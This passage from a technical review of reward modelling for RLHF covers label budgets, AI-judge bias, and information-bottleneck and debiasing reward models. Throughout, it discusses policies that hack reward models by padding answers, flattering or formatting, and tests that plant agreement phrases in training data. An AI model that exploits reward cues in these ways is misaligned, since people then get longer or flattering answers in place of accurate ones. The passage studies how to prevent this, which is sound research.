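$$\frac{A}{n_{\text{true}}} + \frac{P}{n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{pref}}}$$

plus a term that the split doesn't affect. Here $P$ is the variance in true scores that a preference explains beyond what the AI guesses already explain, $A$ is the variance that remains, and the two $n$'s count the answers with a true score and those with only a preference. If $A = P = 0.5$, spending $1,200 on 120 true scores gives 0.0083. The best split, 100 true scores and 200 preferences, gives 0.0067, which is 20% lower. Preferences are worth buying whenever $P/(A+P)$ exceeds their price relative to a true score. Here, they must explain more than a tenth of the remaining variance.

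Some true scores are always necessary. If the guesses are 6 and 9, a preference shows only which is closer to the true score. If both guesses are too high, no number of preferences can reveal the correct average. Dong and colleagues show that the estimate can't converge on the right value if the share of true scores is negligible.

The full method also chooses which items to label, and it needs an initial set of true labels to estimate quantities like $A$ and $P$. It applies only indirectly to reward models, because it estimates a statistic rather than training a model. The real-data test measured how hedging relates to politeness in online requests. Dong and colleagues calculated each preference in that test from a human score, so the preferences added no errors beyond those in the scores. Preferences from a hurried judge would explain less variance and be worth less money.

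### Demonstrations and comparisons

People can also demonstrate a task instead of judging attempts at it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that demonstrations provide more information than comparisons when people are reliable, but less when they are erratic. In their model, reliability is a coefficient $\beta$ that multiplies rewards, much as Xing's attention multiplier does.

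A small example shows why the order reverses. Suppose there are 100 routes and four equally likely candidate rewards. Each candidate gives 1 point to a different route and 0 to all the others, so 96 routes score 0 under every candidate. A demonstrator picks one of the 100 routes with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$. A comparison is between two of the four routes that can score a point.

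| Reliability $\beta$ | Chance of demonstrating the best route | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

An erratic demonstrator usually picks one of the 96 worthless routes, and that choice gives no information about which reward is right. Developers can leave those routes out of a comparison.

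Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, in which slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating each person's reliability from tasks with a known reward produced better learned rewards than assuming $\beta = 1$, especially when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, overestimating reliability did more harm than underestimating it.

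The study doesn't account for the time each kind of feedback takes. In the table, a reliable demonstration is worth about four comparisons. If it takes ten times as long as a comparison, comparisons are a better use of time, at least until their answers start to overlap.

### Whose preferences the budget serves

The Skywork annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. By contrast, *MM-RLHF* (2025) argues that human judgement is particularly valuable for ambiguous questions and closely matched answers.

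Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide human labels among people when an AI model predicts some people's preferences better than others'. They define $U_i$, the quality of the labels for person $i$, as one minus the average squared error. Buying a true label removes the error on one comparison, and the value of doing so is roughly proportional to

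$$s \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1},$$

where $s$ is the expected error removed, $w_i$ is the weight the developers give that person and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. When $\rho$ is below 1, the last factor favours people whose preferences the labels represent poorly. With $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, removing the same error is worth 2.5 times as much for someone with $U = 0.7$ as for someone with $U = 0.9$.

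The method can't measure the base model's error before buying a label, so it estimates the error from the predictions of three larger language models. If the base model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers the first answer and the larger models give 20% on average, the expected squared error is 0.65. If the larger models also give 90%, it is 0.09. The method therefore tends not to buy labels where all the models make the same confident mistake about a person.

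With a budget covering 20% of comparisons and $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people gave them more than a third of the labels. Their $U$ rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the average and the score of the worst-represented tenth fell. With the doubled weight and $\rho = -5$, the group's $U$ was about 4 points higher than with equal weights and $\rho = 1$, and the average was at most 0.2 points lower.

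These priorities made little difference to the trained policies. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, no measure of how well the policy predicted preferences varied by more than 0.13 points. Choosing informative comparisons mattered more. With $\rho = -5$, buying 20% of the labels closed 75–86% of the average gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels.

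The true labels in those training experiments were synthetic preferences of invented people. In a small test, 13 human raters ranked answers by how well they suited these people. On average, the policy trained with 20% of the true labels ranked about the same as the one trained with all of them, but the raters put the latter first more often (38% against 27%).

### Biases from the AI judge

A common objection to AI labels is that they pass the judge's biases on to the reward model. People have biases too, but one AI judge can repeat the same mistake across millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues compared several labelling methods against their human-verified labels.

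| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

This supports the objection to unguided AI judges and suggests that human guidance corrects many of their errors. But the people who made the verified labels used AI tools and AI-written guidelines, so the comparison favours methods that also use them.

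Tests of the reward models offer some evidence against the objection. On comparisons where the wrong answer has the better style, the team's 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the previous best open model. AI labels and automatic filters had shaped most of its training data. However, the team's smallest model scored only 54.8% after training on the same data, so good data alone doesn't remove the bias. The team didn't train a matching model on human labels alone.

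Human labels on randomly chosen pairs can reveal a bias that all the AI models share, which comparing the models with each other won't. At $0.50 each, 1,000 labels cost $500. Suppose the accurate answer is shorter in 5% of pairs, and the AI judge gets 40% of those wrong. The sample would contain about 50 such pairs, including 20 that the judge got wrong. That is enough to notice the bias if the labellers know the medicine and someone sorts the errors by length.

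## Compressing what the reward model keeps about a response

An ordinary reward model computes its score from a long vector that a language model produces as it processes the answer. That vector can record the answer's length, tone and formatting as well as its accuracy, and the standard training loss does not penalize keeping any of this information. An information bottleneck is a training objective that lets the latent representation keep what helps predict the preference label and penalizes whatever else it retains about the answers.

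Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. Miao, Zhang and colleagues applied it to reward models in *InfoRM* (2024), hoping that compression would remove spurious features such as length without anyone having to identify them.

### From mutual information to a training loss

Let $X$ be a pair of answers, $Y$ the preference label and $Z$ the latent representation. InfoRM aims to maximise

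$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

The first term is the information that the representation gives about the label. The second is the information it gives about the answers once the label is known, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of that information. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the attention multiplier.) If the representation of the warfarin pair records that both answers discuss a blood thinner, that detail counts towards the second term, because it does not help predict which answer won.

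Nobody can calculate either term directly, since that would take the probability of every possible answer. Miao and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound. They start by simplifying the penalty. The model computes $Z$ from the answers without seeing the label, so anything $Z$ reveals about the label is also information about the answers:

$$I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

The conditional term is therefore never larger than $I(X;Z)$, so replacing it with $I(X;Z)$ can only lower the objective. The replacement changes little in practice because, apart from a constant factor, the original objective with a penalty weight of 0.1 is the same as the simplified one with a weight of 0.091.

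Next come two bounds:

$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y\mid Z)\big], \qquad I(X;Z) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid X)\,\|\,r(Z)\big)\big].$$

In the first bound, $q$ is the reward model's prediction of the label from the representation. The bound equals the true mutual information if the prediction is perfect and is lower otherwise. Training can ignore the entropy $H(Y)$ because it doesn't depend on the reward model. In the second bound, $p(Z\mid X)$ is the distribution of representations for a given pair, and $r$ is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. The exact quantity would compare $p$ with the average distribution over all answers, but that average is unknown. Any substitute for it makes the divergence larger or leaves it the same.

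The last step makes the encoder concrete. For each answer, the language model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ in every dimension, and the representation is a random draw,

$$z = \mu + s\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise from the standard bell curve. Drawing the noise separately means that training can still adjust $\mu$ and $s$ by gradient descent. A small network $g$ then turns $z$ into a reward. With $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the chosen and rejected answers, and $D_w$ and $D_l$ for their divergences from the bell curve, training maximises

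$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(g(z_w)-g(z_l)\big) - \beta\,(D_w + D_l)\big].$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry fit. Only the penalty and the noise are new.

For a single dimension, the divergence is

$$D = \tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1\big) - \ln s.$$

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, because its value is noise whatever the answer contains. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 incurs a penalty of $0.125 + 0.693 \approx 0.82$ nats. If both answers in a pair use the dimension this way and $\beta$ is 0.1, the objective falls by 0.16. To offset this, the dimension has to raise the typical probability that the reward model gives to the judge's choice from 50% to about 59%, assuming the model would otherwise be at chance.

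Without the noise, the encoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every difference between answers, and $g$ could magnify the differences again. With noise of standard deviation 1, distributions with means of 0.1 and −0.1 overlap so much that $g$ can hardly distinguish them.

### Results with simulated and real labels

The 2024 simulation follows the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter model based on Vicuna, a chatbot, stood in for the human judge and labelled pairs of answers to 20,000 instructions. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They trained Pythia reward models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each.

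With the standard reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the learned reward kept rising, and flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without flipped labels. A KL penalty made the standard model more stable, but weights above 0.001 limited the gold score, and no setting matched InfoRM. InfoRM was also more robust when the policy trained on instructions from a different dataset.

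Random label flips are an easy test, though, because they weaken every cue equally, whereas hurried judges who choose the longer answer all err in the same direction.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested InfoRM on human preference data with four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of policies trained on other reward models, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won, then the percentage it lost; the rest were ties. The ensemble averages the scores of several standard reward models.

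| Policy | Helpful prompts, against standard | Helpful, against standard with KL penalty | Helpful, against ensemble | Harmlessness prompts, against standard | Harmlessness, against standard with KL penalty | Harmlessness, against ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 64.4 / 9.9 | 49.2 / 15.3 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 54.3 / 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 40.3 / 20.2 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.6 / 28.1 |
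| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 34.8 / 22.0 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 49.6 / 19.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 37.3 / 21.3 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 52.7 / 11.7 |

The standard reward model without a KL penalty is a weak baseline, because its policies deteriorate late in training and few developers would train that way. On helpful prompts, InfoRM also easily beats the standard model with a penalty. On harmlessness prompts, which test how the policy handles harmful requests, the two are about even. InfoRM wins 31.8% of these comparisons and loses 31.6%, averaged over the four policies, but it loses more often than it wins with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

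Miao and colleagues say that InfoRM leaves some reward hacking on harmlessness prompts. Adding a distance penalty based on InfoRM's representation, covered in a later section, turned both of those losses into wins. The results also depend on the mix of training prompts, which in the main tests was half helpful and half harmlessness. With twice as many helpful prompts as harmlessness prompts, InfoRM beat the penalised standard model on harmlessness prompts by 44.4% to 11.4%.

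InfoRM and the standard reward model were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same sources as the training data. Seven of the eight differences were under half a point. On RewardBench, which the reward models had not trained on, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate.

Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote considerably shorter answers. Both papers treat this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. It is weak evidence, because rambling is one thing policies do when they exploit a reward model, and anything that prevents the exploitation will shorten the answers. A more direct test would measure how well the representation predicts an answer's length.

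### InfoRM in another group's tests

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) used InfoRM as a baseline for their method, BNRM. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B on 40,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, InfoRM raised accuracy from 64.5% to 71.2% with Gemma 2B and from 75.7% to 79.2% with Gemma 2 2B. On held-out comparisons from the training source, accuracy rose 2.8 points with the older model and fell 0.6 with the newer one. The larger gains away from the training data broadly match what Miao and colleagues found.

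The benefit did not carry over to the policies. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The printed averages for the baselines don't match the benchmark scores in their rows. Recalculated from those scores, the averages are 67.4% and 62.0% for the InfoRM policies and 67.5% and 62.1% for the models they started from. These benchmarks don't measure how much people like an answer, so InfoRM may have made improvements that they don't detect. Duan and colleagues, as a rival group, may also have spent less effort tuning InfoRM.

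### When a shortcut is worth its price

InfoRM rests on the premise that information irrelevant to the label is irrelevant to people. Substituting the identity from the derivation into the original objective gives

$$(1+\beta)\,I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The first term rewards every feature that predicts labels, whatever the reason. Suppose judges choose the longer answer in 65% of comparisons. Knowing which answer is longer then reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to about 0.93 bits. Length therefore carries about 0.07 bits of information about the label, and the bottleneck can keep that information.

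Whether it does depends on $\beta$. An exact record of which answer is longer takes up to 1 bit, but the encoder can save by keeping a blurred one. Suppose the record is right slightly more than half the time, by a margin $\delta$. Because length itself agrees with only 65% of labels, the record predicts the label with a margin of just $0.3\delta$. When margins are small, information grows with their square, so each bit of the blurred record yields $0.3^2 = 0.09$ bits about the label. More generally, if a feature agrees with a share $p$ of the labels, the final loss favours keeping it when

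$$(2p-1)^2 > \beta.$$

| Share of labels the feature agrees with | Information about the label | The bottleneck keeps it if $\beta$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.0018 bits | 0.0025 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.01 |
| 65% | 0.07 bits | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.64 |

This calculation treats each feature as a yes-or-no fact and considers it on its own, so the thresholds are only a guide. Miao and colleagues got their best results with 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$. At that value of $\beta$, the bottleneck would narrowly drop length if length agreed with 65% of labels, and would keep it at 70%.

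The table also shows a drawback of raising $\beta$. In the warfarin example, hurried judges chose the accurate answer only 52.5% of the time. If accuracy predicts their labels no better than that in general, any $\beta$ high enough to remove length also removes accuracy. Raising $\beta$ first removes the features that predict choices least well, so a feature that people would care about on reflection but judges rarely notice is among the first to go.

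Any compression penalty, however small, can remove length if the representation already holds a better explanation of the labels. The pharmacists always choose the more accurate answer, which is also longer in 950 of 1,000 pairs. If the reward model can recognise accuracy reliably, length adds nothing and the penalty removes it. But if the language model recognises the more accurate answer only 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, then length is the better predictor, at 95%. On the warfarin pair the two cues conflict, and the best prediction from both gives the long, wrong answer a 68% chance of winning. A bottleneck's objective rewards good predictions, so it gives no incentive to correct this.

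So compression mostly removes weak predictors and details that matter for only a few labels. Dropping these reduces accuracy on the training source only slightly and can improve it on other sources, which fits both groups' results. Strong cues are harder to remove. On RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, InfoRM gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points over the standard model in the 2025 tests. The next section covers methods that target a named cue, such as length.

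### Bottlenecks and wrong labels

Label noise makes $\beta$ harder to set. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, a feature that agreed with 90% of the correct labels agrees with only 70% of the recorded ones. The feature's threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.16. A value of $\beta$ that suits clean labels can therefore remove useful features when the labels are noisy.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* that when some recorded labels are wrong, an objective that rewards information about the labels also rewards information about the mistakes. They trained a bottleneck model to classify the items in a network called Cora after corrupting 40% of the labels. Accuracy fell from 69.5% after 20 passes through the data to 55.1% after 100, which is consistent with the model first learning the general pattern and then memorising errors.

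The bottleneck failed more abruptly in their image test. They randomly corrupted half the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes. An ordinary network reached 79.4% accuracy, while a bottleneck with $\beta = 0.01$ scored 10.0%, no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues present this as another sign of vulnerability to wrong labels, but a fall to chance accuracy looks more like a result of excessive compression than of memorised mistakes. They also report that a large $\beta$ can make training collapse and that their own method improves as $\beta$ falls.

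That method, LaT-IB, gives the network two encoders, one intended for the pattern behind correct labels and the other for the pattern behind wrong ones. After some ordinary training, it classes an example as clean if the first encoder predicts the label well and the two encodings are similar, and as noisy if the prediction is poor and the encodings differ. Each encoder then learns mainly from its own group. In the final phase, a label only has to be predictable from one of the encoders, and a further penalty discourages the two from storing the same information.

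LaT-IB reached 88.0% accuracy on the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, compared with 73.8% for an ordinary bottleneck. One method that cleans the labels before applying a bottleneck reached 91.2% on the same labels, although Huang and colleagues argue that this two-stage approach is inferior in principle. LaT-IB was more accurate than that method when the researchers also distorted the images to cause errors.

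These experiments all classify images or items in networks, and the results may not carry over to preferences. If judges reliably favour long answers, labels that follow this habit are easy to predict, so the sorting step would treat them as clean. It might treat a careful judge's choice of the short warfarin answer as noise.

Flipping 25% of the preference labels in the InfoRM simulation didn't cause a collapse, so bottlenecks can tolerate some label noise. How much presumably depends on $\beta$ and on whether the errors are random.

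### Non-negative factors and sparse networks

BNRM, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, also adds noise and a penalty to the representation, but it gives the representation a different shape. It describes each answer by a list of factors $\theta$, none of which can be negative, and computes the reward as

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k,$$

where the weights $\Phi$ are the same for all answers and can't be negative either. The penalty pulls both towards distributions that favour sparsity, with most values close to zero. An answer then activates few factors, and a factor whose weight is near zero has almost no influence on any score.

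Suppose one factor tracks accuracy and another tracks detail. The short warfarin answer has activations of 2 and 0.5, and the long one has 0 and 3. With weights of 1.5 and 0.1, the short answer scores 3.05 and the long one 0.3. If the weight on detail were also 1.5, the long answer would score higher, at 4.5 to 3.75. Because the weights can't be negative, the reward model can't subtract points for padding and must instead reward whatever padded answers lack.

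Duan and colleagues looked at how the weights changed the ranking of pairs on RewardBench. In 65% of pairs, the activations alone already ranked the right answer higher, and the weights widened its lead. In another 26%, the activations alone ranked the pair wrongly, and the weights corrected the order.

Sparsity doesn't determine which factors keep their weight, though, so a factor for detail is still useful to this model if it predicts many labels. The penalty's contribution may be small, since the researchers found that a penalty weight of 0.00001 worked well. At that weight, even 1,000 nats of divergence would change the objective by only 0.01. They also report that BNRM beats the standard model even at extreme penalty weights, which suggests that the non-negative structure and the noise account for much of the improvement.

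BNRM's reward correlates less with length than the standard model's, but BNRM is barely better at picking the right answer when the wrong one is longer and better formatted. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, which test this case, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for BNRM. The standard model picked the better answer in only 33.6% of these pairs, and BNRM did so in about 36%, inferred from its other scores on the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%.

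With 40% of its training labels wrong, BNRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model trained with 10–20% wrong. In a best-of-$n$ test, its reward stayed consistent with a gold reward model's as optimisation increased, while the standard model showed reward hacking.

The results for trained policies are less clear. One Llama policy trained with BNRM averaged 75.0% on the eight benchmarks, up from 67.5%, but nearly all of the gain came from two of them, a reading test and a trivia test. The other averaged 62.3%, barely above its starting point of 62.1%, and policies trained with four of the five rival reward models did better once their averages are recalculated. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the BNRM policy's answer 51% of the time and its starting model's 31% of the time. This suggests training helped, but a policy trained on a standard reward model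 might have improved as much.

A more literal kind of compression, used in robotics, removes connections from the reward network. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues proposed R2N (Robust-to-Noise) in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024). R2N starts with only a fraction of the possible connections between the inputs and the reward network. During training, it repeatedly removes the weakest connections and adds new ones elsewhere, so that useful inputs gradually gain connections. R2N outperformed several other methods in simulated control tasks where up to 95% of the inputs were irrelevant and a computer program supplied the preferences.

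Those distractors had no connection with the task, which makes them the easiest kind to discard. A sparse network could still keep inputs that are slightly correlated with the true reward, like the joint speeds in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task. Sparsity also can't help when the error involves an input that the reward model needs, as in their Feeding task.

### Whether compression saves labels

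The InfoRM comparisons keep the number of labels fixed, so they show greater robustness but not that InfoRM needs fewer labels. Miao and colleagues give a theoretical bound on the gap between training error and expected error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows and as the representation keeps less information about its input. This bound gives little support for replacing labels with compression, because it covers new comparisons from the same source as the training data, and there InfoRM was hardly more accurate than the standard model. LaT-IB addresses wrong labels, and the result for R2N concerns irrelevant inputs.

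On RewardBench, Duan and colleagues report that BNRM with Gemma 2B, trained on 1,000 comparisons, matched a standard reward model trained on 20,000. They report similar trends on other datasets, and the results of their larger experiments are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy in per cent on held-out comparisons from the training source, then on three benchmarks from other sources: HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench.

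| Reward model | Comparisons | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 / 70.3 / 69.1 / 64.5 | 74.5 / 84.2 / 73.3 / 75.7 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 / 73.4 / 71.2 / 68.2 | 76.6 / 86.4 / 75.2 / 77.5 |
| InfoRM | 40,000 | 71.6 / 83.9 / 71.4 / 71.2 | 73.9 / 83.9 / 74.6 / 79.2 |
| BNRM | 40,000 | 74.2 / 83.6 / 75.2 / 72.5 | 77.2 / 87.8 / 76.8 / 79.7 |

BNRM trained on 40,000 comparisons beats the standard model trained on 400,000 on all four measures. InfoRM trained on 40,000 beats that same standard model on three of the four measures with Gemma 2B, but only on RewardBench with Gemma 2 2B.

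These savings look larger than they are because the standard model gains little from extra data here. Ten times as many comparisons raise its accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, so any method that adds 4 points appears to save 90% of the labels. The claim about 1,000 comparisons also relies on a weak baseline, since the standard Gemma 2B model scored just 64.5% on RewardBench with 40,000 comparisons.

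High accuracy on benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. For the policy experiments, Duan and colleagues started from a strong existing reward model and fine-tuned it on a separate high-quality preference dataset. To show that BNRM reduces the number of labels needed to train a good policy, they would need to train policies on rewards learned from 1,000 and 20,000 comparisons and have people judge the answers.

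## Blocking length, flattery and other unwanted cues

The bottleneck in the previous section can keep a cue such as length if the cue predicts enough labels. Developers who already know that length shouldn't affect the score can specify it as a cue to block. The reward model still keeps information that helps predict the label, but training penalises any information about the blocked cue. With length blocked, the representation of the two warfarin answers could encode which one gets the interaction right but not which one is longer.

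A mild imbalance in the labels is enough to make reward models favour longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that judges chose the longer answer in 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on these datasets gave rewards that correlated strongly with length.

### Penalising information about a named cue

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose a method called DIR. It aims to maximise

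$$I(\hat Y; X) - \lambda\, I(\hat Y; b),$$

where $X$ is the question with its two answers, $\hat Y$ is the preference that the reward model predicts, and $b$ is the unwanted cue, such as which answer is longer. Raising the first term amounts to the usual Bradley–Terry fit. Mutual information in the second term also covers patterns that a linear correlation misses, such as a reward that peaks at medium length.

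Like InfoRM, DIR replaces the exact quantities with bounds, and training lowers an upper bound on the second term. The reward model computes its prediction from an internal representation $H$, so the prediction can't contain more information about the cue than $H$ does. A small classifier $q$ then learns to predict the cue from $H$, which gives

$$I(\hat Y; b) \le I(H; b) \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log q(b\mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log q(b\mid H)\big].$$

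The first average uses each pair's own cue, and the second uses cues taken from other pairs. Suppose $b$ takes its two values equally often and the classifier is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The averages are −0.33 and −1.20, so the bound is 0.88 nats, while the true information is 0.37 nats. The bound is loose, but it falls to zero when the classifier can do no better than guess. The bound is reliable only if the classifier is good, so training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the cue harder to predict.

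Taken literally, this objective would penalise a perfect reward model. In the medical example, the more accurate answer is longer in 95% of pairs, so correct predictions also carry 0.71 bits of information about which answer is longer. DIR largely avoids this by always subtracting the rejected answer's representation from the chosen one's. If the chosen answer is always more accurate by a similar amount, that difference gives no clue about length. But if larger gaps in accuracy go with longer answers, the penalty also removes some information about accuracy.

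Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, formatting and flattery, using reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward fell modestly, from 0.53 to 0.47, which was the lowest of the methods they compared. A policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 63.9% for the best rival. About three-quarters of the gain over the baseline came from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, the policy's answers averaged 679 tokens instead of 754, and 54.3% of the time an AI judge preferred them to the baseline's answers.

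The paper also adds the DIR penalty to DPO. For one of the two policies, it reports an average score of 60.1%, a gain of 6.8 points over ordinary DPO. However, the benchmark scores in that column average 56.3%, so the gain is 3.1 points.

To test formatting, the team added pairs containing the same answer with and without bold type or a list, and labelled the formatted version as better. These false labels made up about 2% of the training data, yet a standard reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR, these figures were 51% and 52%. Deleting the false pairs worked as well on this measure but lowered scores on RewardBench by 4 to 8 points. It's hard to see why removing so few false labels would lower the scores, so some of the differences between these models may be due to chance.

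The flattery test added "Yes, you are right." to some training answers. In one version, 40% of the pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it was on the chosen answer. With the phrase added to the rejected answers at test time, a standard reward model was right 82.6% of the time, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. But DIR also improved on the standard model, from 84.8% to 89.1%, when the phrase was equally common on chosen and rejected answers in training. That training data created no bias towards the phrase, so much of DIR's benefit may come from a more general effect of the penalty.

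### Splitting the representation

ODIN, an older method from 2024, gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length so that length has less influence on the policy. This works for a cue that developers can measure as a number, but every cue needs a new output.

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It splits the representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only the "causal" part. A bottleneck limits how much information the causal part can hold. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so the other part must hold whatever the causal part drops. A second reward predictor learns to predict preferences from that other part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

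This last step may work against the method's purpose. If judges often choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training tends to remove it from the "non-causal" part. The decoder still needs length, so training also tends to move it into the part that determines the reward. Only the bottleneck counteracts this, and it mostly removes weak predictors.

The test results were better than this argument suggests. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. They then added the phrase to both chosen and rejected test answers with a 30% chance. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. The phrase is a clear example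 of a strong cue unrelated to quality, though it is hardly flattery.

On mathematics, CausalRM gave short and long solutions nearly the same average reward, while the other reward models gave short ones higher rewards. The policy trained with CausalRM reached 74.0% on problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model. The InfoRM policy fell from a starting point of 66.9% to 48.0%, so compression alone can make a policy much worse.

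Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, also split the representation, but they start from a named cue. Their method, CARD, first trains an encoder and decoder to reproduce the text without preference labels. One part of the representation may vary with the cue, and a penalty keeps the other part independent of it. A small reward model then learns from the preference labels using only the independent part.

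In the flattery test, a phrase of agreement accompanied the correct answer at varying rates. CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second test, where the colour or size of shoes predicted whether a review was positive, the figures were 60% and 31%. The models were small and old (BERT and GPT-2), and CARD's worst results were not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

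### Whether preference data meet the theorem's assumptions

Ng and colleagues prove that the wanted part of the representation is identifiable, meaning that a learner that matches the true distribution of texts and cues must recover exactly the information in that part, though possibly in a different form. The theorem relies on three conditions that are hard to meet with preference data.

The theorem applies only if the wanted features are statistically independent of the cue. In the medical example, accurate answers tend to be longer, so accuracy is not independent of length. Accuracy would then count as spurious under the theorem's definitions, and a reward model that used only the independent features would ignore it. The flattery test also violates this condition, because the phrase accompanied correct answers more often than wrong ones in training. The theorem therefore can't explain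 why CARD did well there.

Each text must also correspond to exactly one setting of the hidden features. The theorem treats these features as continuous, but texts are made of discrete words. A continuous quantity has more possible values than there are texts, so the match can only be approximate.

The remaining condition is that the probability of every event involving the spurious features changes with the cue. Ng and colleagues say that a cue with two values is enough, but such a cue can never satisfy the condition if it is taken literally. Suppose an answer's enthusiasm runs from 0 to 1. Without a flattering phrase, every level is equally likely, and with the phrase, each level's likelihood is proportional to the level itself. The chance that enthusiasm is below 0.1 or above 0.9 is 20% in both cases. A representation could therefore record how far enthusiasm is from 0.5 while staying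 independent of the phrase.

A second theorem covers the case where the unwanted cue is unknown but several people have given labels. It treats the features that affect everyone's judgements as the wanted ones. This requires each person's reward to depend on every wanted feature, and no unwanted feature to influence everyone. Accuracy would therefore be excluded if one judge ignored it, and length would be kept if all the judges favoured longer answers. The theorem also assumes linear rewards and enough variety among the judges to separate the features. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known cue.

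### Changing the training data

Developers can also change the reward model's training data instead of its design. For example, they can pad the short warfarin answer with empty sentences and label the two versions a tie, to show that padding shouldn't affect the score. If the edit really leaves quality unchanged, nobody has to judge the pair.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on earlier work showing that ties reduce reliance on spurious features in DPO. They explain that an unwanted cue can predict the winner directly or by correlating with a feature that people want. Both patterns come from the data source, so collecting more ordinary comparisons from it doesn't remove them. Ties break these patterns because the two versions in a tied pair each win half the time and don't differ in the features people want.

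If $m$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two versions, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest when $m = 0$. The strength of the correction is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with $m = 2$ therefore pushes about 7.6 times as hard as one with $m = 0.2$, and a tie with $m = 0$ changes nothing.

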